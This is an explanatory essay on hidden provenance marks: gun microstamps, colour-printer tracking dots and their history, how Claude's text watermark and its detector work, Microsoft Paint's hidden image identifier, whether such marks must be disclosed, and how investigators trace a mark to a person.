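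The department responded to the problem of incomplete codes by comparing a partial microstamp to a partial licence plate or fingerprint, which can narrow the possibilities without identifying a single one. The codes on the Davis pins had eight letters or digits and began with two letters for the make, such as "SW" on the Smith & Wessons. If two of the eight characters are illegible and the examiner can see where the gaps are, 36 × 36 = 1,296 codes fit. A longer code with two gaps would leave the same number.

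Most of those 1,296 codes may belong to no gun. Suppose California had ten million microstamped pistols and the makers had assigned eight-character codes at random. Six legible characters have about 2.2 billion possible combinations, so the chance that another pistol also matches is roughly 1 in 220. With three characters missing, the chance is still only about one in six. With four missing, about six other pistols would match on average, and the police would need other evidence to choose between them.

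Numbering pistols in order would waste this advantage. If the last two characters are lost, up to 1,296 pistols from one production run could fit, all of the same model. If the two letters for the make are lost instead, the rest of the code may still point to a few guns. The licence plate comparison is therefore fair, but how useful a partial code is depends on how the codes are assigned before the pins are engraved. Ordinary marks on the case can also help, because they show features of the gun's design.

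A misread character is worse than a missing one, because the examiner doesn't know to allow for it. On the Norinco rifle's cases, a deformed "D" often looked like a "0" or an "O". If codes are consecutive, a wrong reading may well give another pistol's code, but if they are random it will almost always give a code that no gun has, and the examiner will notice. Printers have better protection against misreading. The DocuColor grid has 21 separate parity checks, so a random scatter of dots would pass them all only about once in two million tries. A check character in each microstamp would do a similar job, but the other characters would have to be smaller.

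A shooter who fires several times gives the police more than one chance to read the code, much as the repeated grid on a printed page does. If each case has a 54% chance of showing the complete code, five cases give about a 98% chance that at least one does, provided the failures are independent. Extra cases help with double strikes and drag, which vary from shot to shot, but not with a flat character on the pin, which is missing from every case.

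### How a text watermark works

A detector finds a watermark in text by counting small coincidences and testing whether there are too many to be due to chance, since no single character carries the mark.

A language model writes one word at a time, or strictly one word or piece of a word. For each position it has a list of candidates with probabilities. After "The weather today was cold and", to take Anthropic's example, "overcast" and "grey" are both likely and "sugary" is not. Normally a random number settles the choice. A watermark takes the randomness from a secret key instead. Scott Aaronson proposed this approach in 2022, and SynthID-Text, the method behind Claude's watermark, belongs to the same family. It runs a knockout tournament among many candidate words, but one round with two candidates is enough to show the principle:

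1. The model works out the probabilities of the next word as usual.
2. The software draws two candidates at random according to those probabilities. Both draws may give the same word.
3. For each candidate, it feeds the secret key, the last few words of the text and the candidate itself into a mathematical function, which returns 1 or 0. The result behaves like a coin toss, except that the same input always gives the same answer.
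4. A candidate with a 1 beats a candidate with a 0. If they tie, the software picks either one.
5. The winner goes into the text, and the process starts again for the next word.

A detector with the key can check a finished text without the model or the original conversation. It works out the 1 or 0 for each word in its context and counts the ones, or hits. When someone writes without the key, about half the words are hits, whatever the writer's style, while text from the marked model has a higher proportion.

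The number of extra hits depends on how much choice the model had. If the two draws give the same word, the chance of a hit stays at 50%. If they differ, the winning word is a hit unless both candidates have a 0, so the chance is 75%. If the draws differ 40% of the time, for example, the overall hit rate is 0.6 × 50% + 0.4 × 75% = 60%.

Both candidates come from the model's own list, so the watermark can't introduce a word from outside it. Averaged over all possible keys, each word is chosen exactly as often as it would be without a watermark. Anthropic reports that Google DeepMind tested the effect on quality by sending part of Gemini's traffic through a watermarked version, and found no significant difference in users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings.

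### From a count of hits to a decision

A hit rate of 60% is hard to tell from 50% in a short text. The usual measure is the z-score, which says how many standard deviations the count lies above what chance would give. For a text of n words with a 50% chance of a hit on each, the expected number is n/2 and the standard deviation is √n/2, so

z = (hits − n/2) / (√n/2)

A 25-word paragraph with 15 hits has a hit rate of 60%. Chance would give 12.5 hits on average, with a standard deviation of 2.5, so z = 1. A 400-word text with the same hit rate has 240 hits. Chance would give 200 on average, with a standard deviation of 10, so z = 4. At a steady hit rate of 60%, z equals 0.2 × √n, where n is the number of words, so four times as much text doubles z.

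Whoever runs the detector must then choose a threshold, the z-score above which the detector reports a match. The table shows what several thresholds mean for this simplified watermark, using the normal curve as an approximation.

| Threshold (z) | Human texts flagged per million | Marked texts missed, 400 words | Marked texts missed, 900 words |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 22,750 | 2% | Under 0.01% |
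| 3 | 1,350 | 15% | 0.1% |
| 4 | 32 | 50% | 2% |
| 5 | 0.3 | 85% | 15% |

The false-match rate depends only on the threshold, but the missed-mark rate also depends on the length of the text. For a given length, a threshold that gives fewer false matches also gives more missed marks. Both rates can be low when the text is longer.

Suppose a university ran a million 400-word essays through this detector, and Claude had written 1% of them. At a threshold of 3, the detector would catch about 8,500 of the 10,000 marked essays and wrongly flag about 1,340 of the others, so roughly one accused student in seven would be innocent. At a threshold of 4, it would catch only 5,000 but wrongly flag about 31, or one in 160 of those flagged. A fact-checker deciding which articles to look at more closely might accept a threshold of 2, but nobody should expel a student on that basis.

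Anthropic does not state a threshold or either error rate in its August account or its help page on marking, so outsiders can't say where Claude's detector falls in such a table. The real method should need less text than the simplified one, because each round of the tournament leaves its own trace in the same word. Repeated text also breaks the assumption that hits are independent. A contract that repeats a clause ten times gives the same hits ten times, and a detector that counted them all could find a strong match by chance. Counting each repeated phrase once avoids this.

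### Short, factual and lightly edited text

Anthropic lists very short passages among the texts that may carry no detectable mark. At a 60% hit rate, a 25-word text averages z = 1, and a threshold that low would flag almost 159,000 human texts per million, so a sentence quoted on social media has too few words to test.

Factual text carries a weak watermark for another reason. After "Isaac Newton's most famous work was called Principia", the only correct next word is "Mathematica", so the watermark has no choice of words to influence. The same is true of most computer code, although comments leave some freedom. Suppose the two draws differ only 8% of the time in a factual passage. The hit rate then falls to 52%, and a text needs about 10,000 words to average z = 4, compared with 400 before.

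When Claude proofreads a person's work, nearly all the words are still the person's. If Claude changes 40 words in a 1,000-word essay, at the usual 60% hit rate, the essay gains only about four hits over chance. That gives z = 0.25, which no detector could distinguish from zero. Similarly, a 400-word passage by Claude averages z = 4 alone, but a 2,000-word article containing it averages only about 1.8. A detector can test each passage separately, but each extra test adds another chance of a false match.

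Editing a watermarked text weakens the mark quickly. The function in step 3 uses the preceding words, so changing a word spoils the check on that word and the next few. If the function uses the preceding four words and an editor replaces one word in ten at random, only about 59% of the words are unchanged and still follow their original four words. The average z-score of a 400-word text then drops from 4 to about 2.4. This is consistent with Anthropic's statement that light editing probably won't remove the watermark completely, but a text that was easy to detect may no longer pass a strict threshold.

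Developers who use Claude Sonnet 4.6 can change how freely the model chooses among candidate words, and its output may not reliably carry the mark if they don't use the standard settings.

A strict threshold protects people only against chance matches. If someone writes an article in Portuguese and has Claude translate it into English, the translation will have a full-strength watermark, because Claude chose every English word. The detector's result correctly indicates that Claude was involved, but it doesn't mean that Claude wrote the article.

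## Secret marks and disclosed marks

A detector helps only people who have a reason to look for a mark. Until October 2004, hardly anyone outside police forces, central banks and the printer industry had a reason to look for one on a colour print. The tracking dots were a covert mark, because those who ran the system kept its existence from the people whose pages carried it. A mark can be hard to see without being covert. Nobody can read a microstamp without magnification, but legislators in California, New Jersey and New York proposed, debated and voted on microstamping in public.

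There are also degrees between complete secrecy and full publication:

- Covert: the existence of the mark is secret.
- Opaque: people know that the mark exists but not what it records or how it works.
- Keyed: people know what the mark records and how it works, but need a secret key to read it or test for it.
- Open: anyone with the right equipment can read the mark.

| Mark | Degree | Reason |
|---|---|---|
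| Tracking dots before October 2004 | Covert | Printer owners in general knew nothing of them |
| Xerox DocuColor dots since 2005 | Open | EFF published the code |
| Dots that nobody outside has decoded | Opaque | People can see the dots but not read them |
| Microstamps | Open | The code consists of ordinary letters and digits |
| Claude's text watermark, 11 to 14 August 2026 | Opaque | Anthropic had announced it but not explained it |
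| Claude's text watermark since then | Keyed | Anthropic has named the method and keeps the key |
| Microsoft Paint's pixel mark before 21 August 2026 | Covert | Microsoft's help page for Paint did not mention it |
| Microsoft Paint's pixel mark since then | Opaque | Only Microsoft knows what records, if any, go with the number |

One small exception is the ring of notches on the firing pins tested at Davis, which patents kept opaque.

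The scale describes marks and leaves out registries, which can stay closed even when a mark is open.

Cryptographers usually assume that an opponent will eventually learn how a system works, so they put all the secrecy into a key, which the owner can change. The Dutch linguist Auguste Kerckhoffs set out this principle in the nineteenth century, and cryptographers have followed it since. The DocuColor dots had no key, so their secrecy depended on nobody looking closely. Once people did, comparing test pages was enough to break the code.

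### How the dots became an international system

The evidence for the early history is thin. In *Tracing Paper*, an essay in the magazine *Logic*, Anzuoni credits the first dots to Fuji-Xerox, a Japanese-American joint venture, in the mid-1980s, and writes that Japan was the first government to require traceable codes. Anzuoni cites no document for either claim. For the United States, Anzuoni relies on industry insiders, who said that no law required the dots but that a machine without them might be hard to sell there.

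The paper trail begins in the 1990s. EFF obtained some of the papers from the US Federal Reserve, the European Union released others, and *Tracking dots in printers* draws on both. Europe's central banks feared that affordable colour copiers would let almost anyone print money. They had a study group on colour copying, which became a body called SSG-2 when Japan and North America joined. Anzuoni dates its first meeting to January 1993. The industry was then almost entirely Japanese and negotiated through the Japan Business Machine Makers Association (JBMA), which proposed a "voluntary arrangement":

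1. Each manufacturer made its copiers and printers put a code on every page.
2. Once a year, the manufacturer sent a list of its codes to the JBMA, which compiled the lists for the police.
3. The manufacturers supplied a program called BITMAP. An officer scanned a suspect banknote on an ordinary PC, and the program matched the dots to a manufacturer.
4. The officer then called that manufacturer's contact person, whose name came with the software, to find out which machine had made the note. SSG-2 recorded that the companies would do this "at no additional cost".

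By 1998 about 23 countries were receiving BITMAP, still on floppy disks. The central banks also checked that companies did what they had agreed to do. In 1997 SSG-2 was collecting information about manufacturers that were slow to help, and it told the US Secret Service to send the JBMA any complaints about response times.

All of that comes from letters, minutes and reports. *Tracking dots in printers* presents some other points as inferences, saying that the system "seems" to have started in 1993 and that BITMAP "appears" to name only the manufacturer. It also says the companies were motivated by fear of a ban or crippling regulation if their machines became tools for counterfeiters. That is plausible, but none of the documents it quotes states this motive.

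Both starting dates can be right, since Fuji-Xerox could have printed dots in the 1980s before anyone set up an international system for reading them. It is harder to say who was behind the system. EFF wrote that manufacturers added the dots at the request of the Secret Service, but in the SSG-2 papers the Europeans lead and the Secret Service is one participant among many. American pressure may have mattered more for machines sold in the United States.

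Elected politicians hardly appear in the story. In 2003 the Council of the European Union agreed to fund a tracing centre at Europol, the EU's police agency. The text described BITMAP as "based on an identification of offset processes". Offset is the plate-and-roller method used by commercial presses, whereas laser printers use toner, so even a careful reader might not have realised that it was about office copiers. *Tracking dots in printers* found no evidence that elected officials anywhere weighed the pros and cons, but it drew only on papers that became public, and governments may hold others.

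### How the secret came out

Police and companies in a growing number of countries kept the secret for about eleven years, counting from 1993. It came out when the Dutch journalist Wilbert de Vries reported on the site Webwereld that the railway police were using the dots against a gang that forged train tickets. He had learned this from anonymous sources in the force. *PC World* covered the Dutch case on 26 October 2004. On 22 November it published an American story, which quoted Lorelei Pagano, a counterfeiting specialist at the Secret Service, on the agency's use of the marks.

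EFF (2005) recounted both articles in a records request to the Secret Service dated 27 July 2005. It also quoted a German product sheet in which Xerox told customers that the DocuColor 5252 puts a mark on each copy that is invisible under normal conditions and can identify the machine if necessary. Xerox wrote that it did this in line with the "Forderung" of numerous governments. EFF translated the word as "standards", but "demand" is closer and makes the governments' role clearer.

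The sheet complicates Anzuoni's claims that no manufacturer told its customers about the codes and that Xerox admitted to them only after the Dutch story. EFF's letter doesn't date the sheet, so Xerox may have written it before or after the story broke. Either way, a line in the German paperwork for one large office machine would not have reached many of the people whose pages carried dots.

Besides technical details, EFF asked for any memoranda on why the agency should not publicise the marks, and for records showing who had decided to keep them secret, when, and on what authority. It also asked for cases in which anyone had used the dots to identify anonymous letters, pamphlets or posters. In its letter, EFF could say only that the dots "likely" encoded a serial number and a maker's name. Later that year its team decoded the DocuColor pattern, so the mark was no longer secret on that line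 of printers.

In 2012 the Secret Service answered a records request by naming ten companies that had cooperated in tracing counterfeiters: Canon, Brother, Casio, HP, Konica, Minolta, Mita, Ricoh, Sharp and Xerox. Dave_Minsky summarised the response on the news site Slashdot in *FOIA Request Shows Which Printer Companies Cooperated With US Government*. A company could print dots without being on the list, so the summary's joking advice to buy from other companies would not reliably avoid them.

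According to Anzuoni, EFF concluded that all the major manufacturers mark their colour laser prints in some way. This is an inference from the dots that EFF and its volunteers had seen on pages from many machines, but the Secret Service's list and the SSG-2 papers make it a good one. Anzuoni also reports that EFF passed on hints from industry engineers about a newer generation of marks that might not use dots. The evidence for these newer marks is hearsay, and researchers can only guess at how they would work, for example through tiny changes in the spacing between words.

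A disclosed mark can also become unreadable to outsiders again. Xerox dropped the grid that EFF had decoded. Anzuoni tried a decoding program from TU Dresden on pages from two Xerox machines, and it failed on both, although dots were plainly visible under ultraviolet light on a page from one of them, a small DocuColor. Outsiders know much less about a machine bought today than EFF learned in 2005 about printers of that period.

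### The number in a Paint picture

Microsoft Paint can now generate pictures from a written description, and on recent computers with a suitable chip it does so on the machine itself. Xusheng Li, a developer at the software company Vector 35, reports taking the program apart to see how this works in *Microsoft Paint and Photos Embed Server-Issued GUIDs as Invisible Watermarks* (2026). Li noticed that a file called Watermarker.dll was 1.67 megabytes, which seemed far too large for its apparent job of stamping a small Copilot logo in the corner of a picture. Anthropic had just announced Claude's text watermark, which made Li wonder whether Paint had a hidden one too. Li had an AI tool analyse the file, and it found one.

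The process, as Li reconstructed it, runs as follows:

1. The user types a description. Paint sends it to a Microsoft server, which checks it for harmful content.
2. The server returns a revised description and a GUID, or globally unique identifier, a 16-byte number that no other request should share.
3. The computer generates the picture.
4. Watermarker.dll builds an 18-byte message from a fixed first byte, the GUID and a check value, which is the sum of the GUID's bytes modulo 256. That makes 144 bits.
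5. The program hides the message in the pixels and places each bit at least three times, presumably so that undamaged copies can outvote a damaged one.

Paint has a setting for the Copilot logo with the choices Never, Always and Ask every time, but it does not affect the hidden number. If Paint cannot embed the number, it reports an error and gives the user no picture. Microsoft's Photos application uses the same mechanism but returns the picture even if marking fails.

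According to CyberInsider, Li found a second link. Paint attaches C2PA metadata when it saves a picture, and in the example Li captured, the metadata contained the same GUID as the pixels. It also listed the marking method as "com.microsoft.invismark.1". The name resembles InvisMark, a system that Xu and colleagues at Microsoft published in 2024, but that doesn't prove the two are the same. Both carry a 128-bit identifier, but the published version can correct errors, while the check value in Paint's message can only detect them.

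Office Watch's *Microsoft AI Images can Carry Your Personal ID Tag* reports that marking a test picture changed 193,376 of its 262,144 pixels, almost 74%, and calls the changes "not subtle". But that count doesn't show how much each pixel changed. A mark can alter every pixel and remain invisible if each change is tiny.

Whether the number identifies the user depends on Microsoft's records. Microsoft states on its help page, *Use Image Creator in Paint to generate AI art*, that users must sign in with a Microsoft account and that it collects device and user identifiers along with their prompts to prevent abuse. The server that receives a prompt also issues the number, so Microsoft could easily store the two together. Nobody outside the company has shown whether it does, or for how long. Microsoft also promises there not to store the pictures, but anyone who found a picture elsewhere could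 read the number from it, and a prompt stored with that number would be enough to link the picture to the user.

News reports both overstated and understated what the marks do. Office Watch called the number a per-user tracking tag, which goes beyond the evidence. Tom's Hardware's *Microsoft Paint and Photos apps add invisible watermark to AI-generated content* described the marks as merely a way to show that AI had a role, but Microsoft wouldn't need a different number for each picture to do that. Tom's Hardware also quoted a suggestion that the mark may be a response to the EU's AI Act, which requires a machine-readable mark but not one specific to a prompt. A less worrying explanation is that Microsoft wants to recover lost metadata, as InvisMark was designed to do. The matching numbers fit this explanation and a system for tracing users equally well.

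Microsoft had disclosed part of this before August. Its help page for Image Creator states that pictures made with any AI feature in Paint contain a C2PA manifest, which is a form of metadata. Its guidance on the version that works on the user's own computer explains that the computer generates the image while Microsoft's servers run the safety checks. The Image Creator page doesn't mention a mark in the pixels, or that the server checking the prompt also issues a number for the picture. *Microsoft AI watermarks in Paint and Photos are linked to user IDs*, a forum post by nicolaasjan, reposts a news report that says Microsoft had disclosed the marking but not the details. This is fair for the metadata, but someone who had set the visible watermark to Never had no reason to suspect a second, hidden one. The reports by CyberInsider, Tom's Hardware and Office Watch quote no reply from Microsoft.

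Li could find the mark because the code that embeds it is on every user's computer, whereas Anthropic adds Claude's watermark on servers that outsiders can't inspect. If Anthropic had said nothing, somebody would have had to suspect a watermark, collect a great many of Claude's answers and look for word choices that repeated too regularly. Outsiders are therefore much less likely to discover a covert mark in an online AI service, so its users depend more on the company to disclose it.

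### How Anthropic announced Claude's watermark

Anthropic disclosed its watermark in two steps. Blopig's *Claude now watermarks its text* dates the first announcement to 11 August 2026. On a help page, Anthropic told users that new Claude models would embed an imperceptible watermark in their text, and that it "doesn't change the meaning, quality, or readability" of a response. The page did not explain how the watermark worked. The United Nations University could offer only what it called informed speculation about the method, based on published research. Academics wondered whether Claude was hiding invisible characters that a simple search could delete.

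In an explanation dated 14 August, Anthropic named the method and said it did not use hidden characters. It said it was marking text worldwide because it had no durable way to limit the marks by region. The mark had gone unexplained for three days, while the printer dots had stayed secret for at least eleven years. Most of the models released before August had yet to receive the watermark.

The delay still annoyed people, including John Gruber, who writes the technology blog Daring Fireball. In *Anthropic’s ‘Watermark’ Text Adulteration in Claude Is a Perversion of Writing*, Gruber (2026) recalls that he had believed the help page. He reasoned that a watermark that left the meaning unchanged could not work by choosing words, so he guessed that it used invisible characters. When he read the explanation, he felt misled. He argues that no two synonyms mean exactly the same thing, so "leaped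 at the chance" is not the same sentence as "jumped at the opportunity". He wants a language model to pick the best word every time, and accepts only compromises that serve him, such as those for speed and cost.

Gruber's argument about quality is weaker than his argument about wording. He describes a scheme in which the software sorts words into "green" and "red" lists and slightly favours the green ones. UNU had guessed at a similar scheme, but the method Anthropic adopted doesn't favour any words on average. Claude already chose at random among several good words before it had the watermark, so Gruber's complaint is really about random choice rather than the watermark.

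But he has a point about the help page. In the fuller explanation, Anthropic wrote that when Claude chooses between "overcast" and "grey", the meaning is "largely the same either way", which is a more careful claim than "doesn't change". The watermark does not change average quality, but the sentence a user receives will often differ from the one an ordinary random draw would have produced, and its meaning may differ a little too. Anthropic could have written that on 11 August, but the original sentence was still on the help page in December.

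### Must a hidden mark be disclosed?

EFF's objections to the printer dots and the complaints about Paint rest on much the same argument, which can be set out in four steps:

1. A hidden mark affects the interests of the people whose output carries it.
2. They can protect those interests only if they know that the mark exists and what it records.
3. Nobody may impose such a mark on people who have no chance to protect their interests.
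4. A hidden mark is therefore legitimate only if the people who carry it know that it exists and what it records.

The conclusion follows, so anyone who rejects it has to reject one of the premises.

How much a mark affects people's interests depends on its payload. The DocuColor dots can expose the writer of an anonymous letter. A zero-bit mark reveals much less, but it can still do harm. An author whose work Claude has translated could be accused of using a machine to write it, and would need to know about the watermark to explain the detection result.

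The history of printer dots supports the claim that people need knowledge to protect themselves. Before October 2004, nobody outside the system could object to the dots. After the story broke, EFF demanded the records, and Anzuoni reports that in 2008 the EU's commissioner for justice wrote that such tracking "may give rise to the violation of fundamental human rights". The dots are still in use, however, and a buyer who dislikes them may find that every colour laser printer in the shop has some kind of mark. But people who know about yellow dots can at least print a sensitive letter on a black-and-white printer, which has no yellow toner.

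The premise about imposing marks is the easiest one to attack, because governments do many things to people secretly. But it holds if it requires only that the public know about the practice, without a separate notice each time, which would add little. Phone taps are secret only in the particular case. The police don't tell suspects they are listening, and most people accept this, but the law that allows taps is public, a judge usually has to approve each one, and the police are supposed to tap only suspects. The printer dots, however, went on everyone's pages, no American law required them, and no parliament is known to have debated them. Microstamping laws meet the standard of public knowledge, as does Claude's watermark, even though Anthropic doesn't attach a warning to every paragraph.

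Defenders of secrecy reply that disclosure warns offenders. A counterfeiter who has read about the dots will use another machine, or buy one second-hand for cash. This is a serious point, but a mark that nobody knows about can't deter anyone. Suppose a covert mark leads the police to 30 of every 100 counterfeiters, so that 70 get away. Now suppose the mark is made public, 20 of the 100 give up, and half of the remaining 80 learn to avoid it. The police catch 30% of the other 40, which is 12, and 68 get away. On these invented figures, publicity is slightly better. If only ten gave up, 76 or 77 would get away, and secrecy would be better. Which policy works better depends on how many offenders give up and how many learn to evade the mark, and nobody kept such figures for the dots.

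Some evidence suggests that publicity did not make the dots useless. Europol was still handling requests to trace them in 2007, three years after the Dutch story, although there are no figures from before 2004 to show whether they had become less useful. Offenders may never hear of a mark, or may forget it. Knowing about the dots also helps some people more than others, because a pamphlet writer can switch to black and white, while a counterfeiter needs colour and has to find an inkjet or an untraceable machine. Keeping the dots secret therefore does most harm to people with a lawful reason for anonymity.

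The objection to disclosure is strongest against publishing the key. If the key to Claude's watermark were public, anyone could run the detector, and a cheat could keep changing words until the result came back negative. But the argument for disclosure is only that people should know the mark exists and what it records, and they can know both while the key stays secret.

Anthropic discloses more than the argument requires by also publishing its watermark's weaknesses. Its help page lists six older models whose text may not reliably carry the watermark at unusual settings. This helps a student who wants to cheat, but it also warns a teacher or fact-checker that a negative result doesn't prove a text wasn't written by AI. Microsoft could tell users about the number in Paint's pictures, what records it keeps with the number and for how long, at even less risk, because a forger would learn nothing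 about removing it that Li hasn't already published.

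## Tracing a mark to a person

Suppose a detector has worked perfectly, and the police know which printer made a forged ticket. They still don't have a suspect. Attribution, which means working out who is responsible for an output, takes three inferences:

1. From the mark to its source: this ticket came from that printer.
2. From the source to a name on record: a shop sold that printer to a certain customer.
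3. From the name to the person who acted: that customer printed the ticket.

The police need sales records to learn who bought the printer, and witnesses, door logs or a confession to learn who used it. The table gives an example of how each inference can fail.

| Inference | Colour print | Cartridge case | AI image with an identifier |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mark to source | Nobody available can decode the pattern | Somebody has moved the firing pin to another pistol | Editing has damaged the number |
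| Source to name | The dealer kept no record of the buyer | The first sale left no usable record | The company has deleted its log |
| Name to person | Colleagues share the printer | A thief or a later owner fired the pistol | Several people use the account |

### From a forged page to a customer

American investigators went straight from the dots to the manufacturer. According to *Government Uses Color Laser Printer Technology to Track Documents* (Tuohey, 2004), Xerox kept a customer database and shared the information with the government. Peter Crean, a senior research fellow at Xerox, compared the dots to a license plate. The comparison is good because a plate leads to a car's registered owner, who may not have been driving.

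The Dutch police had to trace printers through the sales chain. *Police can now trace printed materials* (John, 2005), a 2004 PC World story reposted on an activist news site, describes how the number on a page showed the country and the dealer that had received the printer. The dealer could then identify the shop that sold it. In the train-ticket case, two officers visited a large distributor. Its director said the officers knew exactly which printer they were after and wanted the buyer's name, but the company's records showed only the batch in which the printer had arrived. They left with sales information on about a hundred printers.

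A police spokesman said the method had worked in the past but gave no details, so the public knows much about only one Dutch case. When the story appeared, the trace in that case had stalled between the printer and its buyer.

Even a perfect sales record may lead only to a business with hundreds of customers. When EFF began collecting dot patterns, its staff printed test sheets on seven Xerox machines in five San Francisco copy shops, most of them branches of FedEx Kinko's. Tracing any of those sheets would have led only to the shop. The police could then have tried to match the time encoded in the dots to a card payment or a camera recording, if the shop still had one.

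Other traces identify only the model of the machine. In 1971 activists raided an FBI office in Media, Pennsylvania, and sent copies of its files to news outlets. Copiers had no tracking dots then. Anzuoni writes that Xerox helped the FBI identify the copier as a Xerox 660 and supplied a list of customers who leased that model, but then refused to help further. More than 200 agents worked on the case, but nobody was ever prosecuted for the raid. Anzuoni blames Xerox's refusal for this, though a list of everyone who leased a 660 was already a poor lead.

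### From banknotes to other documents

Function creep is the use of a system for purposes beyond the one that justified it. The central banks that negotiated the printer system in the 1990s wanted to trace forged money, and in 2000 Europol still described its register as covering counterfeit currency from traceable colour copiers. In 2003 EU governments agreed to fund a database that would hold personal data on companies and people connected with a trace. By 2007, according to *Tracking dots in printers*, Europol was handling more requests about documents than about forged euros. By 2009 it was offering to decode the dots itself and to train other forces. Czech police experts named Ukraine and Turkey among the countries that asked for Europol's help most often.

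The 2007 comparison comes from this one history, which gives no counts, so documents may have made up anywhere from just over half of the requests to nearly all of them. The history also doesn't describe the documents. If most were forged passports, a crime similar to counterfeiting, few people would object, but more people would probably object if they were anonymous letters. The shift beyond banknotes is well supported, though, because the Dutch police were already using the dots against ticket forgers in 2004. It also needed no new technology, since a printer puts the same pattern on a banknote, a ticket and a letter.

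Any limits came from the companies. Crean told EFF that Xerox handled Secret Service requests case by case and identified machines only for suspected counterfeit currency, never for pamphlets or letters. In Fox News' *Secret Tracking Codes Found in Laser Printers*, another Xerox spokesman said more broadly that the company responded to requests from law enforcement. Even a strict policy at the manufacturer would not bind a distributor. The director who received the two Dutch officers had his own sales records and could decide whether to share them.

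### What led to Reality Winner

Many people believe that the dots gave away Reality Winner, a contractor at a US government agency's facility in Georgia. On 5 June 2017 the news site The Intercept published a top-secret report by the National Security Agency (NSA), and the Justice Department announced Winner's arrest shortly afterwards. The same day Robert Graham of the security firm Errata Security explained how to find the yellow dots in the published scan, which encoded a printing time of 6:20 on 9 May. Fortune (2017) reproduced a post by Ming Chow, who got the same result by entering the pattern into EFF's decoding tool.

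The dots didn't contain a name, but Graham argued that the NSA logs every print job and so could look up who had used that printer at that minute. That was a reasonable guess, though the FBI gave a different account of how the agency found the leaker.

The account comes from two sworn statements by an FBI agent, Garrick (2017), in *Application for a Search Warrant*, and Garrick (2017), in *Affidavit in Support of Application for Arrest Warrant*. The main events were these:

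- 24 May: A reporter sent pictures of the document to a contractor he knew and asked whether it was genuine. He mentioned that it had come by post, with an Augusta postmark. Winner lived in Augusta. The contractor thought the document was a fake.
- 30 May: The news outlet contacted the agency about its story and gave it a copy of the document.
- 1 June: The agency notified the FBI. The contractor also told the agency about the reporter's approach.
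- 3 June: Garrick questioned Winner at home. She admitted printing the report, taking it out of the office and posting it to the outlet.

In between, the agency had examined the copy and its own computers. The pages looked creased, which suggested that someone had printed them and carried them out. An internal audit found that six people had printed the report. The agency then searched the desk computers of all six, and only Winner's showed e-mail contact with the outlet. Other records showed that she had searched for the report on 9 May, printed it the same day, and printed no other intelligence report that month.

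In the documented account, the creases led investigators to the print log, the log narrowed the search to six people, and the e-mails narrowed it to Winner. Garrick doesn't mention the dots. The public decoding of the dots can't have led to her, because she had confessed two days before the scan appeared.

The agency could still have read the dots in the copy it received on 30 May. Anzuoni writes that the scans The Intercept sent for checking had them. emptywheel's *Which Was a More Sensitive Open Secret Revealed*, a post on a national security blog, finds nothing about dots in the official record but doesn't doubt that the NSA or the FBI used them to confirm that they had the right person. Garrick doesn't mention the dots, but he may have left them out, since he wrote that he was giving only enough facts to establish probable cause.

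Investigators might also have had good reason to want the dots. The e-mails that set Winner apart dated from March, weeks before the report existed, and concerned transcripts of a podcast. Plenty of innocent people write to news sites about podcasts. If the six had printed the report at different times, the minute and the printer number would have separated them far better. Garrick gives no time of day for Winner's printing, so nobody outside the investigation can check whether the log records her printing at 6:20, but the date in the dots matches the date in the log.

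This account comes from the government. The Intercept's *Statement on Justice Department Allegations* (2017) maintains that the outlet received the document anonymously and did not know who sent it, and warns that the affidavits contain unproven assertions. Winner at first pleaded not guilty, despite her confession, but a court later convicted her.

The agency's print log would have given it the list of six people even if the report had come out of a black-and-white printer, which wouldn't have added the dots. Without the log, the dots would have identified only the printer and the minute of printing.

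Most offices are closer to the second situation. Suppose forty people share a colour printer, and one of them prints an anonymous letter accusing a manager of fraud. The dots identify the printer and give the time as 18:20 on a Thursday. Without a print log, the employer might check the door records and find that three of the forty were still in the building, at most one of whom printed the letter. If nobody reset the printer's clock when summer time began, the letter was actually printed at 19:20, and the employer has checked the door records for the wrong time. A print log would be better, but it records the account that sent the job, and the writer may have used a colleague's unlocked computer.

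### Dating the Pokémon cards

A date can be useful even if nobody ever finds the printer. In 2024 collectors paid high prices for what seemed to be prototype Pokémon cards from the game's development in the mid-1990s. The grading company CGC had certified them. In January 2025 a buyer who posts as pfm checked their cards for yellow dots. Kotaku's *Vintage Pokémon Card Collecting World Rocked By A Possible Flood Of Fakes* (2025) brought the story to a wider audience.

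In the forum post *Many of the Pokemon playtest cards were likely printed in 2024*, pfm showed that many of the cards had the same kind of grid as the Xerox DocuColor. The year column showed 24, and the same serial number appeared on many cards. For these cards to be genuine, a 1990s printer would have needed its clock set 28 years ahead. Stern reported in *CGC recalls more than 1,500 Pokémon cards amid forgery investigation* that within days CGC had asked owners to return 1,561 cards for examination. Stern put total sales at more than $1 million, including one card that sold for $204,000.

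A card with a print date of 2024 can't be from 1996, but a card without a date could be from any year. Some cards were printed in a black-and-white process and had no dots. Others had a pattern with no readable date, though pfm suspected it included the code of a printer model from about 2016. To read the dates on the dated cards, the collectors needed only EFF's twenty-year-old work on the code, without the manufacturer's help or customer records.

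The dots didn't show who was responsible. The repeated serial number means one machine printed many of the cards, and the police could ask its manufacturer who bought it. The collectors had no access to that information, and according to a later post in the same thread, no evidence had surfaced about who had printed the cards or submitted them for grading.

### From a cartridge case to the first buyer

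When American police recover a gun, they can send its serial number to the Bureau of Alcohol, Tobacco, Firearms and Explosives, a federal agency. The bureau asks the manufacturer where it shipped the gun, then contacts any wholesaler and finally the dealer, who looks up the buyer. A microstamp would let the police start with a cartridge case instead, but the trace would use the same records and still end with the first person who bought the gun from a dealer.

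Those records do not cover resales. California requires most private sales to go through a licensed dealer, so its records may also show a later owner. Where no such rule applies, or where people ignore it, detectives have to ask the first buyer who got the gun next, then ask each later owner the same question. Suppose a pistol is resold three times, and each seller is able and willing to name the next owner 70% of the time. The police would reach the last owner in about 34% of cases (0.7³).

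When a microstamped pistol is stolen, the usefulness of the trace depends heavily on whether the owner reported the theft. Suppose a thief takes the pistol from a parked car in Fresno, and somebody fires it in Oakland a year later. If the owner went to the police at the time, the trace leads detectives to the date and place of a break-in, for which they may already have a suspect. If the owner never reported it, they can still say the gun was stolen, but a guilty owner would say the same, and the code on the cartridge case can't show whether it is true. The time since the sale can help a little. The buyer, or whoever sent the buyer to the shop, is a natural suspect if the shooting happens nine days after the sale, but the buyer's name is much less useful after nine years.

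### The registries in Maryland and New York

Maryland and New York tried to trace cartridge cases to gun buyers using the scratches that every pistol leaves by accident, rather than an engraved code. A Maryland law of 2000 required manufacturers to fire each handgun before its sale in the state and send in the spent case. The state police were to store an image of the case's markings and compare it with cases from crime scenes.

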